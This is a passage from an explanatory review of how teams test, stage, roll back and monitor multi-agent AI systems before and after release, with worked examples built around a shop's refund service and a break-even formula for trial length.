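To see what the gate missed, Maiorano had a language model and two people judge 60 replies without seeing the gate's results. The model rejected 9 of the 40 replies the gate had accepted, for reasons such as cut-off text, invented product features and the wrong language. Some of these rejections may be mistakes, since the model agreed with one person on 80% of the replies and with the other on 73%. The two people agreed with the gate on 67% and 63%, little or no better than chance. Part of that disagreement was unavoidable, because the gate had rejected 16 of the 60 replies for slowness, which a reader can't see.

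The published pseudocode mistakenly rejects a build if any measure is below its threshold, even response time, for which lower is better. Followed literally, it would have promoted none of the 38 builds. The real gate evidently worked differently, but a team should still test its own gate with one build that should pass and one that should fail.

### Compatibility gates for provider updates

Maiorano's gate is for changes the team makes itself. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose one for changes that a model's provider makes without changing the model's name. The team first writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements. It groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and the gate checks each group separately, so a high score in one can't make up for a failure in another. In their example of a coding assistant, database code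 must pass more than 95% of its tests, every structured output must have the right format, and no output may violate the security rules.

The evidence is a small manual trial with 25 prompts, each run three to five times on several Claude models through the web interface. Database and login code stayed stable across models, while structured output changed more. One model wrote JavaScript when asked for Python. A database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues read this as a sign of a silent update, but with so few runs it could equally be chance. Five clean runs in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%, so a rule of "no violations" means little without many more runs. The paper lists thresholds and the number of runs as open problems.

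"Gate" is a slightly misleading name for this check when a model is updated silently, because customers are already using the changed model by the time the tests fail. The team can then only adapt its prompts or switch to a fallback. The fallback is a different configuration, so it needs its own chain tests in advance.

### Upgrade and rollback experiments

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a staged upgrade process, although only on a single agent controlling a simulated robot arm. Before a new skill became active, software checked whether the rest of the system could still call it, whether existing rules still covered it, whether it behaved much like the old one, and whether the system could still recover if it failed. The new skill then had to run both in isolation and alongside the old version before it took control.

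The initial checks blocked 18 of 24 deliberately faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 harmless ones. Parallel running accounted for 40% of the later detections and was the only stage before activation that revealed unstable retries, which the isolated tests missed.

| After six rounds of upgrades | Task success | Unsafe activations |
|---|---|---|
| No upgrades | 65.5% | 0% |
| Every upgrade installed at once | 72.9% | 60% |
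| Staged upgrades | 67.4% | 0% |

The gain in safety is clear, but the staged process kept only 1.9 of the 7.4 points that immediate upgrades added. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the process preserves most of the benefit. The difference in success between staged and immediate upgrades could also be due to chance (p = 0.094). In another experiment, the process stopped every faulty upgrade but apparently also rejected 54% to 64% of the harmless ones. This rejection rate is uncertain because the paper defines it inconsistently.

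Rollback restored a safe, working state in 79.6% of attempts. One of the paper's examples shows how an upgrade can impair rollback even when every action is still within the rules. A new gripping skill succeeds more often but skips an optional alignment check that the rollback procedure relied on. The refund service could have the same problem if the new policy agent stopped recording the original payment condition, because a person taking over the case would no longer know what the customer had asked for. Teams should therefore rehearse a rollback before release, using cases that the candidate has already started.

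### Institutional guidance and binding rules

Reid and colleagues advise testing the assembled system in both of their reports. In the 2026 report, they recommend testing all the agents together, in the configuration that the organisation will deploy, over many rounds of interaction. They also recommend planting faults at the handoffs, such as a missing subagent, a late reply or a corrupted message, and measuring whether the group contains the fault or makes it worse. The refund team could plant such a fault by cutting an intake summary off halfway.

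The 2025 report also advises teams that use a model as a judge to recheck it against human verdicts whenever the agents' models or tasks change. It warns that extra human supervision during a pilot can hide coordination problems, which appear when the supervisors leave.

No binding rule or official standard seems to require a test of the whole delegation chain before release. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. For systems it classes as high-risk, it requires automatic logs, human oversight and monitoring after release, and has provisions on feedback loops in systems that keep learning. If a high-risk system consists of several agents, the whole system would presumably have to meet these requirements, but the Act does not prescribe chain tests. A shop's refund service would probably not count as high-risk.

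Banks have long-standing guidance on the risks of the models they use. According to Narayanan and Nagaraj, it recommends that banks be aware of links between models but has no procedure for handling a model when another it depends on fails validation. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues lists standards for evaluating multi-agent systems among the open problems.

### Agents that belong to someone else

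A team can version only the agents it controls. When a customer's own AI assistant writes the refund request and answers the service's questions, the chain includes an agent whose prompt and model the shop can't see, and which may change at any time.

Reid and colleagues recommend that any agreement between the organisations require joint tests in a shared sandbox. Without an agreement, the team can test against plausible stand-ins for the other organisations' agents, though the results depend on how well the team guesses those agents' behaviour. For the refund service, the stand-ins might include an assistant that confirms a bank card before its owner has received it, and one that repeats the same request every few seconds. Joint test results also stop being valid when a partner changes its agent, so the agreement should require notice of changes, or at least a new test after them.

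An organisation can roll back only its own systems. For example, a supplier that has accepted an order may already have shipped the goods. Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before such transactions become final, which gives people time to intervene but slows every transaction. They also recommend shared identities and signed logs, because without them nobody can join the two organisations' halves of a trace after a failure.

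### Chains formed while the system runs

When an orchestrator invents its own subagents, the team can't approve each chain in advance. It can instead approve limits on the tools any subagent may use, the number of subagents, the depth of delegation and the total spending. Ordinary code can enforce these limits, and ordinary tests can check that it does. The live chain tests then sample the kinds of task the orchestrator will receive, but the team has to accept that customers will trigger chains it has never seen.

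Tight limits make approval easier but rule out many of the tasks that make such a system useful. Reid and colleagues mention two alternatives. One is to have the system submit each plan for approval before it acts, which delays every task. The other is to widen its authority gradually as evidence accumulates, as an employer does with an apprentice, although an agent can't be held answerable as an apprentice can. This approach needs a rule for narrowing the authority again after an upgrade, since the evidence came from an earlier candidate.

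### Behaviour that takes time to appear

Most release tests last minutes, but some failures take days to appear. Agents can build on one another's small errors, fill a shared memory with outdated notes, or develop habits that a fresh copy doesn't have. Reid and colleagues warned in a 2025 report that short tests may miss behaviour that emerges as agents adapt to each other. Even an hour can matter. For example, the bug in Claude Code appeared only after a session had been idle.

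A team can reach some of this behaviour sooner by copying saved notes and long conversations from the live system, removing personal data, and running the candidate on them instead of on empty memory. It could also move the simulated clock forward between messages, so that logins expire and refund deadlines pass. Neither method reproduces months of contact with real customers. Resetting memory at fixed intervals, or limiting how long an agent may run, keeps the live system closer to the conditions the team tested.

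### Monitoring after release

Monitoring covers requests nobody thought to test, and it is the only way to notice changes a provider makes after release. The inventory Narayanan and Nagaraj propose regularly checks with the provider which model version is running and withdraws an agent's approval if the version has changed. This check relies on what the provider reports, so a team should also repeat a small, fixed set of chain tests every day. If those results shift while the team's own configuration stays the same, that suggests a cause outside the configuration.

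Monitoring is useful for a chain only if it follows each request through every handoff under one identifier. Separate dashboards for the three refund agents could all look normal even if the payment condition is lost between two of them. The team can apply its handoff checks to live traces. It can also compare slower signals, such as complaints, repeated requests and refunds that staff correct by hand.

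Monitoring can't prevent the first failure, and it rarely has a correct answer to compare outputs with. Complaints are a biased sample, because a customer who receives too much is probably less likely to write in than one who receives too little. Human reviewers also miss errors, especially when they approve hundreds of cases a day. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues recommends slipping known bad outputs into the review queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. It also says that reviewers need the authority to stop the system.

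### The cost of waiting

The tests need not take long. In the marketing study, one run of the gate took a median of about seven minutes, and each extra scenario added about six seconds. At that rate, the 912 chain tests for the refund service would take about an hour and a half, even if run one after another. Most of the delay before release comes from the stages with real traffic.

Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how often candidates are bad. Let *q* be the chance that a candidate which has passed its chain tests is still worse than the baseline. Let *L* be the extra failures per day from a bad release, and *T* the number of days it would stay in use if the team skipped the trial. A good release prevents *G* failures a day, and the trial delays it by *D* days. If the trial catches every bad candidate and does little harm itself, it prevents more failures than it causes when:

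$$q\,L\,T > (1-q)\,G\,D$$

In the refund example, a bad candidate causes 74 extra failures a day and a good one prevents 18. Suppose the trial takes 6 days, and a bad release would go unnoticed for 10 days without it. The trial is then worthwhile if *q* is above about 13%, or roughly one candidate in eight. If customers' complaints would reveal the problem within two days, the threshold rises to 42%, and a shorter trial makes more sense.

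This calculation counts every failure equally, so the shop may still want the full trial for any change that affects personal data, even if bad candidates are rare. A severe failure can also be a reason to release sooner. If the baseline is leaking customers' addresses in its confirmation emails and the candidate fixes the leak, every day of testing exposes more customers. The team could pause the confirmation emails while it tests the fix, or release the fix early to everyone with a person checking each message.
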